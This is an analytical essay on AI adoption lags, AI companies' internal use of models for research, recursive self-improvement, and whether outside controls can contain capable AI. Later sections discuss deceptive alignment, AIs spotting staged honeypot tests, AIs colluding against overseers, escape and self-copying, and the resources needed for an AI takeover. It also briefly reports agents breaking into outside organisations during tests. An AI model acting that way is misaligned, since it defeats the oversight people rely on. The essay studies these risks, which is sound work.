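Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, offer a more general reason in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. Some enthusiasts think that bureaucrats carry out their leaders' orders imperfectly and that AI agents could replace them and do so faithfully. Farrell and Shalizi object that much of a bureaucrat's work is choosing between aims that have no common measure. For example, the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the Depression, had to weigh stimulating the economy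 against giving immediate help to the unemployed. An optimiser can find the best mixture of two goals once someone has decided how much each is worth, but it has no objective way to decide that.

People also have conflicting interests. In 19th-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, learnt to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated. A more accurate grading system might have helped them, but the elevator owners would have had good reason to oppose it, however well it worked. Farrell and Shalizi expect established companies to treat AI similarly, using it to strengthen their position against newcomers.

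They grant that language models could make coordination easier. The American armed services use such different vocabularies that they sometimes misunderstand one another, and a model could translate between them. But if the Navy wants to stop an expensive Air Force project, a perfect translation won't make the two services agree.

This is a good argument against the idea that AI could abolish politics, but a weaker one for slow adoption, because people sometimes settle conflicts quickly. The War Production Board, another of Farrell and Shalizi's examples, had to balance military against civilian needs during the Second World War and existed for less than four years. Intense competition between companies or countries might create similar pressure to decide quickly. The essay also contains no data on how fast organisations adopt AI.

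The table sets these barriers beside the ones described earlier:

| Barrier | Does it fall as AI becomes more capable? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which model to use and when | Yes | Use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose automatically |
| Knowledge nobody has written down | Probably, if AI learns on the job | Patel argues that models could not yet do this in late 2025 |
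| Old software | Mostly | Amodei says models can rewrite it once someone tells them to |
| Unreliability | Yes, but slowly so far | Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in assistant tasks |
| Lack of trust | Partly | Claude users delegated complete tasks in 27% of conversations in late 2024 and 39% by August 2025 |
| Proving that failures are rare | Partly | California banned Waymo from freeways although, by its own figures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers |
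| Licensing and liability | No, unless lawmakers or courts act | Upsolve lost in court over who may give legal advice, not over the quality of the advice |
| Conflicting aims and interests | No | Farrell and Shalizi give historical cases but no adoption data |
| Coordination between organisations | Very little | Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology |

More capable AI would mostly remove barriers that a user or a single company faces. Removing the others would require agreement among people with different interests, or a decision by someone with legal authority. The evidence for these remaining barriers is older and consists largely of individual cases, none of which involved an AI that could do most of the work of reform. Alexander expects that AI companies could use superintelligent systems to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Such a system might weaken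 even the last three barriers by changing what the people in charge decide.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites these forecasts and explains that the second milestone also requires economic deployment. However, the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The 69-year gap therefore can't measure a delay between capability and use, and may mostly show how much such forecasts depend on the wording of the question.

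### Testing the two explanations

If capability limits adoption, use should jump soon after models improve. If institutions limit it, adoption should vary widely between industries, even though all of them can buy the same model.

Medicine and law don't look slow to adopt AI when measured by the number of users. Besides the 76% of doctors, Alexander cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 62% of respondents used AI to help them write code. The studies used different questions and samples, so ranking the professions by these figures means little, but the figures don't suggest that regulation stops professionals from trying AI.

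Programmers hand over more of their work to AI than doctors and lawyers do. Amodei says that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic by early 2026. Nothing in the surveys of doctors and lawyers suggests that AI makes anything like that share of diagnoses or legal decisions. Institutional barriers would explain this difference, but limits in capability could explain it too. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, which makes programming easier both to teach to a model and to delegate. Amodei is most confident about progress on tasks whose results someone can verify.

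A fairer comparison would keep the task and the model the same and vary only the institution, as Amodei's account of Claude Code nearly does. A programmer at a start-up and one at a large food company can use the same tool for similar work, but the second gets it many months later because of legal, security and compliance checks. So institutions cause delay even where the technology is ready. Amodei gives no figures, but the delay he describes is much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Neither programmer needs a licence, so a comparison between states with different rules on AI legal advice would be more informative about law.

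#### What AI companies earn

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence for the capability explanation. According to Amodei, it grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is comparable to a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. The run rate was over $47 billion by May 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

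Revenue therefore grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May, compared with about 2.6-fold if it had kept to the previous pace of tenfold a year. Amodei had guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat during the year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, claims that revenue forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic have always been too low, though its author suspects that the companies deliberately set them low.

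Laws and professional rules changed little in those five months, so they cannot have been what held this spending back. New adopters also accounted for only a minority of the growth. Between mid-November 2025 and mid-July 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose by only about a quarter, while Anthropic's revenue grew roughly sevenfold over a similar period. Unless the company took most of its new business from rivals or found it abroad, its existing customers must have been spending several times as much as before. This higher spending is a sign of deeper use, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected to come slowly.

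Revenue is an imperfect sign, because AI companies charge businesses largely by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, rather than by the useful work done. An agent that works on a program for an hour can use a hundred times as many tokens as a chatbot that answers a question about it. If a firm's programmers switch from chatbots to agents, its bill may rise far more than its output. Some customers also resell the models inside their own products, and a start-up can pay for tokens with investors' money long before it has any customers. Total revenue also doesn't show which industries are paying. If most of it comes from programmers, hospitals and courts could have hardly changed.

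Revenue can also underestimate diffusion, because many people use chatbots for free and competition may push prices down even as use grows. A hospital that thoroughly reorganised its work around a cheap model would add less to these figures than a software company that ran expensive agents carelessly.

The public figures are also too coarse to show whether spending jumped after particular releases or followed new products and better salesmanship. In the interview, Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, and $65 billion is about 0.13% of that, so even this growth leaves most work unaffected. The companies could run a much better test with their billing records, which would show how spending by software firms, hospitals and law firms changed in the weeks after each new model, and whether the gap between them widened.

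## If capability runs ahead of use

If models keep improving but people are slow to change how they use them, developers will have systems that can do far more than anyone uses them for. The size of that gap depends on how fast the models improve and how quickly people adopt new uses.

### The size of the gap

Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months, and that people now use AI for what the best systems could already do *L* months ago. The best systems then exceed present practice by a factor of

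2^(*L*/*D*)

With a lag of one year and a doubling time of four months, practice is three doublings behind, so the factor is 8. Longer lags raise it very quickly:

| Lag | Factor if capability doubles every 7 months | Factor if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 |
| 5 years | 380 | 33,000 |

These doubling times refer to the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this length from how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, METR used to estimate that the length doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, its estimate of the recent pace was about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizable share of their computing power on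 reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

Other measures of capability have sped up too. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Halving the doubling time squares the gap between capability and use. With a one-year lag, a doubling time of two months instead of four would turn a factor of 8 into 64.

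The lag can exist even when people use the newest models. A law firm can get a model on the day of its release and still give it only the tasks it trusted last year's model to do.

A model that can finish tasks 8 times as long is also not 8 times as powerful, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense of power as the ability to change one's environment. If a hospital gives two models the same limited access to its records, the one that can finish a two-day programming task has no more authority there than the one that can finish a two-hour task. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard, and a company that needs an agent to succeed almost every time can only give it much shorter tasks.

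METR warns that, with its current tasks, its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the best models reached that level in spring 2026. If the figure kept doubling every four months, it would go from 16 hours to about 260 working years in five years, and it is hard to say what a test of that length would involve. For a lag of 20 years, the formula gives more than a billion billion. The formula is useful for lags of a few years, but for the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, its results mostly show that nobody can extrapolate these trends that far.

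### Inexperience, weak defences and sudden catching up

Institutions learn how a technology fails mainly by using it. California's regulators learned of Waymo's trouble with construction zones because the cars were carrying passengers every day. If firms and ministries use AI only for drafting and summarising, they will see few of the failures that occur when a system works alone for a week, and they will write their rules to deal with the failures they have seen. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

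A wide gap would also weaken defences if defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan write that adversaries, especially states, can match the best systems within months. Suppose an attacker is six months behind the frontier and a hospital's security staff are three years behind. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the attacker's tools could handle tasks about 180 times as long as those the hospital uses AI for. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, and they support giving defenders early warning of new capabilities. But part of their answer depends on the American federal government, which they describe as slow and blame for doing too little of this.

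Use could also rise suddenly if a barrier fell. Suppose a state has kept AI out of legal advice, leaving its lawyers five years behind, and then changes the law. To catch up within a year, the lawyers would have to adopt six years' worth of progress, because AI would keep improving in the meantime. Clients, courts and insurers would have to adapt at the same pace. The rise might be smaller than the gap suggests, though, because removing one barrier may reveal another. Firms might find, for example, that judges still limited their use of AI.

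### The lead an AI would need

However, slow adoption also makes it harder for an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A new AI controls very little in an economy that has barely integrated AI, so it would need a larger lead in ability.

In a crude model, each side's strength in a conflict is its skill multiplied by the share of resources it controls. An AI that controls 30% of the relevant resources would have to be 2.3 times as skilled as its human opponents to match them. At 10% it would have to be 9 times as skilled, and at 1%, 99 times. Limiting an AI's access to bank accounts, factories and government systems would therefore help protect people, whatever the reason for the limits.

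But slow adoption also weakens the human side. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and that it will not be meaningfully more capable than they are. That comparison is much less reassuring if most people use AI badly or hardly at all, as the argument from slow adoption implies. Suppose good use of AI makes people ten times as skilled. In a society that has integrated AI deeply, where the AI controls 30% of resources, it would have to be 23 times as skilled as an unaided person to match its opponents. If AI is barely integrated and controls only 1%, people get little help from it, and it would have to be 99 times as skilled. Shallow integration therefore raises the skill AI needs about fourfold, compared with more than fortyfold if one ignores the help that people get from AI.

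These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how skill trades off against resources. In some conflicts a little access is enough, while in others no amount of skill can replace a factory. The model also holds the AI's share of resources fixed, although a very capable system might increase it. Slow adoption raises both the best systems' lead over everyday practice and the lead they would need to dominate. The gap formula can't show which rises faster, because it compares only task lengths.

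### Progress needs only a few adopters

Only a few companies have to adopt AI for it to speed up AI research. If better AI instead required wide use across the economy, slow adoption would limit the gap between capability and use, because developers would earn less revenue and learn less from their customers.

Those companies also face few of the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital. Their employees are mostly programmers and researchers, they can often check an AI's work by running it, they don't have to negotiate a contract for their own product, and no licensing board decides who may train a model. Their mistakes can still hurt others. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. Until then, few rules had restricted how a company used its own models internally.

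*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI took over research and engineering tasks. The essay predicted that the first stages would take a year or two. This growth would not require any change in how the rest of the economy works.

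The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents, each of which helps to build the next. It holds back one agent from the public to concentrate on research. When it releases a system widely in July 2027, that system is a smaller version of an agent that has already been working inside the company for months. Hospitals and law firms could adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect without delaying this part of the story, because OpenBrain is the main user of its own agents at that stage.

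Real companies also use models that the public doesn't have. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, described three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Customer surveys can't cover such models, so the gap between the best systems and everyday practice is larger than public releases suggest.

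### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on their use of AI in research, but they count different things:

| Claim | What the company counts | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Code that went into the company's shared software | Direct and review the work |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | Work at level 4 of the company's automation scale | Supervise |
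| OpenAI reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Direct the work and set priorities |

The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26%, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Claude's 26% would be about halfway to that threshold only if "leads" and "substantially automates" mean the same thing.

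Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, estimated from the figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good as the old. In a common economic model, output depends on coding and other work in proportion to their shares of a researcher's work. If coding took up a third of that work, eight times as much code would double total output, because 8 to the power of one third is 2. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR, where he works, disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no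 second person did.

Narayanan's group has tested AI on whole research projects. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan acknowledged that developers may soon overcome the weaknesses in judgement and creativity that such tests reveal, and he based his case on other grounds.

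### Whether research has sped up

In September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. But by early November, the company had said in an amended IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI having dramatically accelerated progress, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee.

In an investigation published a few days later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The pace had risen 1.9-fold on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

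METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raised it to 2 times. People remained in charge of the research and mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, employees thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them, and because speeding up each person's tasks doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

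Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

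Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the study as commissioned by Anthropic and notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic before, judging in May 2026 that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

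METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He calculates that the pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds that the acceleration is clear only if one includes the unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued as before. Ajeya Cotra, who debated these questions with Narayanan in 2025 and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

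There are also reasons to think METR's figure is too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI improves fastest on those. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's gains to its rapidly growing spending on computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but spending on experiments or on running the AI assistants could still have contributed.

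### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one, can mean very different things. *Iron Makes Iron* uses "weak recursion" for a technology that is an important input into its own production, as iron tools are in making iron. AI research has worked this way for years. Anthropic's much stricter definition requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, according to the Harvard Gazette article *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). In the same article, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain points out that each generation might also change what counts as "better", so systems a few generations later could be very different from the first.

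Even a fully autonomous loop could produce only a limited improvement. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield a further improvement of *r*%, which yields another of *r*²%, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − *r*) percent, so an *r* of 0.5 doubles the original gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the improvements don't shrink and the total keeps growing.

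Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to *r*, then *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement adds only 11% to 25% to any gain. He concedes that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He also wrote before METR published its evidence from Anthropic. In July 2026, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that models the same question. A single doubling of pace isn't enough evidence to settle it. If the next doubling requires a much larger improvement in AI than the last, progress will settle at a higher speed, but if it requires a smaller one, progress will keep accelerating.

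Amdahl's law applies to research too. If 40% of the time needed for an advance is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, instant coding and analysis would make research at most 2.5 times as fast. Better algorithms could raise this limit by getting more out of each chip. METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has no confidence in that conclusion.

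### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can speed up AI research. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they consider unlimited acceleration in methods possible but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single moment when self-improvement begins. The steady rise in Anthropic's figures fits that expectation, although the share rose quickly, from under 1% to 26% in six months.

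Their main reply is that the bottlenecks are external. New scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, and a society can refuse to let developers scale these up quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that, because of such bottlenecks, superintelligence will not follow from recursive self-improvement. They also thought in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it. In an interview that O'Reilly quotes, Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement would follow the usual patterns of diffusion.

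By 2026 Narayanan's wording had become more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, he said that the framework is correct and useful unless a discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. In the transcript, his example of such a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, a possibility he takes seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over". He and Kapoor had admitted in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds, but in the keynote he made a similar condition part of the claim itself.

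Narayanan's September note responds to Anthropic's chart of the work that Claude leads. He argues that delegating tasks is far from automating a whole process, and that even full automation of a process might not speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in AI research. Even once AI can do any task that people can specify, people will still have to do the hard-to-define work between tasks.

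He also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If every laboratory relies on similar models, their ideas may become more alike and the problem may get worse. This is a reason to doubt that more output means more progress, but METR's main evidence was the benchmark scores of finished models, not the amount of code or the number of papers. The objection would apply to that evidence only if the benchmarks reward the wrong kind of progress.

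The reply about external bottlenecks is strongest for the economy. A faster research loop would not lead a state to license AI lawyers. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar distinction between faster improvement in models and their wider effects, and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer barriers than people often assume. But if this is right, self-improvement would widen the gap, because *D* would fall while *L* stayed the same. With a lag of five years, cutting the doubling time from four months to two would raise the factor from 33,000 to about a billion. A factor that large is not a useful measure of the gap, but it does show that the gap would grow.

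The argument's first premise, that AI has an impact only when people use it, still holds for internal deployment, since a company that runs its own models is using them. The third premise, that use deepens slowly however capable the AI is, does not seem to hold inside AI companies. Cotra and Narayanan agreed in their debate that it would count against Narayanan's view if AI systems in those companies quickly received wide authority. Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision, which is a step in that direction but well short of controlling large sums of money.

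Narayanan now treats full recursive self-improvement as a danger to human control. He welcomes the remaining human bottleneck because it lets people oversee the process, and he thinks a closed loop could remove that oversight. He would rather regulate such loops than limit computing power. In 2025, he and Kapoor advised governments to worry less about the speed of development and concentrate on deployment, but a rule against closed research loops would apply inside the laboratory, before any customer had used the result.

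## Whether power has to wait for integration

A wide gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is dangerous only if unused capability can turn into power. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. By that definition, an AI system that solves every problem in a test has little power while it has no money, no accounts and nobody who follows its instructions. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe a feared route to catastrophe in which greater capability may give AI systems power, and powerful AI systems may then escape human control.

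Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capability will keep rising, so they want to stop it from turning into power by limiting what each system can access and do. Their opponents, in works such as *AI 2027*, doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from gaining power. They concentrate on alignment, which means training AI to act as people intend even when it has the power to do otherwise.

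Most of the tools Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from computer security and safety engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its job requires, so an assistant that books hospital appointments can read the calendar but cannot change a prescription. Auditors check a system before and during its use, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a preset limit. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

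Developers could both limit AI systems' access and try to align them. Suppose each safeguard alone would prevent harm from nine in ten dangerous systems. If the two failed independently, only one dangerous system in a hundred would get past both. But a system that hides its aims could defeat both by behaving well, which would earn it access and make it look aligned.

### Whether people with AI can keep up with AI

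Control is much easier if people who use AI can match an AI that acts alone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they can in most fields. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, although their bodies and brains hardly differ from those of their distant ancestors. Their power must therefore come from knowledge and tools, and AI is another tool. Chess is an exception because fast calculation decides the game. Running a nuclear reactor also demands superhuman speed, but engineers automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the reactor.

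The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes two testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills could bring power without formal access, since a system that could talk its overseers into anything could get them to act for it or give it access. The persuasion prediction is narrow because it covers only acts against people's own interests. In one study the essay discusses, the costliest thing a model persuaded people to do was give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

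In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander agrees that chance limits how good any forecast can be but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Since the 1980s, researchers have identified unusually good forecasters and learnt to combine their predictions, improving on the professional pundits whom someone writing in 1980 might have thought the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that they never meant a fixed biological limit. AI is one of the tools that improve human forecasting, so advances in AI can improve people's forecasts as well as AI's own.

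That answer makes their prediction more plausible but less reassuring. They concede that in chess a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. If people kept up with AI in other fields only by following its advice, they would match its performance without much control over it. They would also need an assistant they could trust more than the system they were trying to control.

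### Trust in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would discover most of the dangerous systems before giving them power. A hospital might first let an AI system draft letters, then let it suggest doses for a doctor to approve, and let it set doses in routine cases only after it had built up a good record. Bad behaviour would show up early, when it would do little harm.

Their main example is the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay replies that nobody would give such a system control of important resources without trying it on something smaller. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. The essay treats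 this kind of testing as a basic part of how organisations adopt technology, and concludes that safety doesn't depend on luck.

The process works well against careless systems. Suppose a company tries out 100 systems, of which 85 are sound, ten are careless and make a serious error in one task out of 100 on average, and five are deceptive and behave perfectly until they have real authority. The company rejects any system that makes a serious error in 500 tasks. A careless system has only about a 0.7% chance of passing, so the company will probably reject all ten. But the five deceptive systems pass along with the 85 sound ones, and would still pass if the company added more tasks of the same kind. They made up 5% of the systems tried and make up almost 6% of those that pass.

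Even for careless systems, the process works only if organisations react to what they see. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its developer, xAI, took it down only briefly, and the AI Futures Project notes that millions of people kept asking it about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a chatbot answering questions on a social network isn't in a position of authority. But the episode shows that customers don't always demand a redesign the way the robot's owner would.

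AI can also influence decisions through its advice, without anyone deciding to give it authority. In April 2025, news outlets reported that the American government might have used a chatbot to calculate its tariffs, because four popular models suggested much the same method. The government denies it. If the reports were right, a chatbot helped set trade policy without first being proven on smaller decisions.

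Another difficulty is that developers keep replacing the software. If a hospital takes two years to move from letting AI write letters to letting it set doses, the model that sets the doses may be several versions newer than the one that wrote the letters. The hospital would then be trusting the new model because of an older model's record. It could repeat the trial with every version, but this would take up much of the time automation was supposed to save.

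### A system that waits for authority

AI safety researchers call it "deceptive alignment" when a system behaves well during testing and early use but turns harmful once it has enough power. Extending trust in stages can't reveal this by itself, because the system's good behaviour in minor roles is part of the deception.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, which developers must work on before release and throughout a system's use. They think the people in charge have several advantages, since those people can examine the inside of the model, use other AI systems to look for deception, and build layers of defence, many of them outside the model. How much examining the model helps depends on research into how models work internally.

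Engineers usually improve a product by studying its failures, but successful deception leaves no visible failure to study. They can get around this by staging an opportunity for failure, such as giving a system what appears to be control of a real bank account and seeing what it does. If the system had a 90% chance of recognizing each test, and the tests were independent, it would have only about a 0.5% chance of recognizing all 50 in a series of 50. But if all the tests had the same telltale flaw, running 50 would be little better than running one. A cautious system could also behave well whenever it was unsure, which would at least keep it harmless for as long as people could keep it in doubt.

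In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five agreed that, on the current trajectory, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. This view makes it harder to treat detecting deception as routine engineering. But it fits the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because they want controls that work even when nobody has detected the problem.

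The dispute is therefore mostly about whether outside controls would hold against a very capable system. Alexander considers these controls valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better solutions. He thinks they might work indefinitely only if AI never became very intelligent or able to pursue its own goals. He compares using them against a much more capable system to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. An organisation facing Mossad also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, and the equivalent worry about AI systems is whether they are aligned.

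In her debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra added that one can't simply rely on some AI systems to watch others, because misaligned systems might work together against their overseers. Narayanan assumed that every model will be able to escape and copy itself, partly because he did not want safety to depend on escape being difficult. He argued that if weak models spread first, people can build defenses and strengthen them as models improve, whereas if all models were contained until containment suddenly failed, society would be left with no practice. But this works only if weaker models cause the same kinds of trouble as stronger ones will, and people would get little practice at catching deception from models too weak to deceive anyone.

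### National power and the spread of technology

There is historical evidence that a country's power depends on its use of technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a country gains economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy, even if the technology was invented elsewhere.

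Ding disputes the leading-sector theory. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of the book, the theory holds that a country rises by being first to dominate new industries, and the historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularise it. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank, that he had been looking for lessons about competition in AI, but that his cases from the two industrial revolutions and from American rivalry with Japan all counted against the theory.

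Japan is the most relevant case because it concerns computing. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States. Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics, and by the end of the decade they sold about half of the world's semiconductors. But leading new industries was not enough for Japan to pull ahead. In the 1990s, American productivity growth picked up and Japan's economy stagnated.

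According to another review, the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding's explanation is that America was better at putting computers to work across its economy. It had what he calls "skill infrastructure", in this case a large supply of software engineers and computer scientists. Banks and chains of shops needed staff who could adapt computers to their accounts or stock, which didn't require inventing anything remarkable, and American companies could hire such staff more easily.

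This matters because the sectors differ greatly in size. Suppose the chip industry makes up 1% of an economy. If it doubles its output and nothing else changes, the economy grows by 1%. If chips instead make the other 99% of the economy 2% more productive, it grows by almost 2%, and it doesn't matter much who made the chips.

The case isn't a clean test of the theory. Japanese share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, which would have hurt growth however well companies used computers. America also led in microprocessors and commercial software, so it was ahead in invention as well as use, though in different products from Japan. A country that led in invention and still fell behind in every part of computing would be better evidence.

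For AI, Ding advises training many engineers and helping ordinary businesses adopt the technology. Wellisz adds that no single country can monopolise such a technology. If that is true of AI, a country that reached a new level of capability first would gain little unless its companies, schools and ministries could use it, and its rivals would have time to catch up. For this reason, Ding expects the United States to be better placed than China.

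### When the actor is a company or an AI system

Ding said in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies have an impact only when they reach a population of potential users. For a general-purpose technology, that population includes nearly every sector of the economy. We would expect this if power means national output, since output is the sum of what everyone produces. But a company or an AI system can gain power over someone without raising a country's productivity.

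A company can also keep its best system for itself. A manufacturer of electric motors earned nothing from a motor it didn't sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Even with a lead in capability, the developer still has to pay for electricity and chips, obey courts, and find customers or investors. But Ding's evidence that countries can't monopolise a technology for long does not show that a company with a secret one-year lead would be harmless.

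Wide use can even concentrate power in the company that supplies the technology. If most banks, hospitals and ministries ran on one developer's model, the whole country would become more productive, but only the developer could change how the model behaved or withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They mention an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and could destroy data everywhere if it misbehaved, and they treat such concentration as a bigger problem than accidents themselves. In this case, power does depend on integration, but very few people end up holding it.

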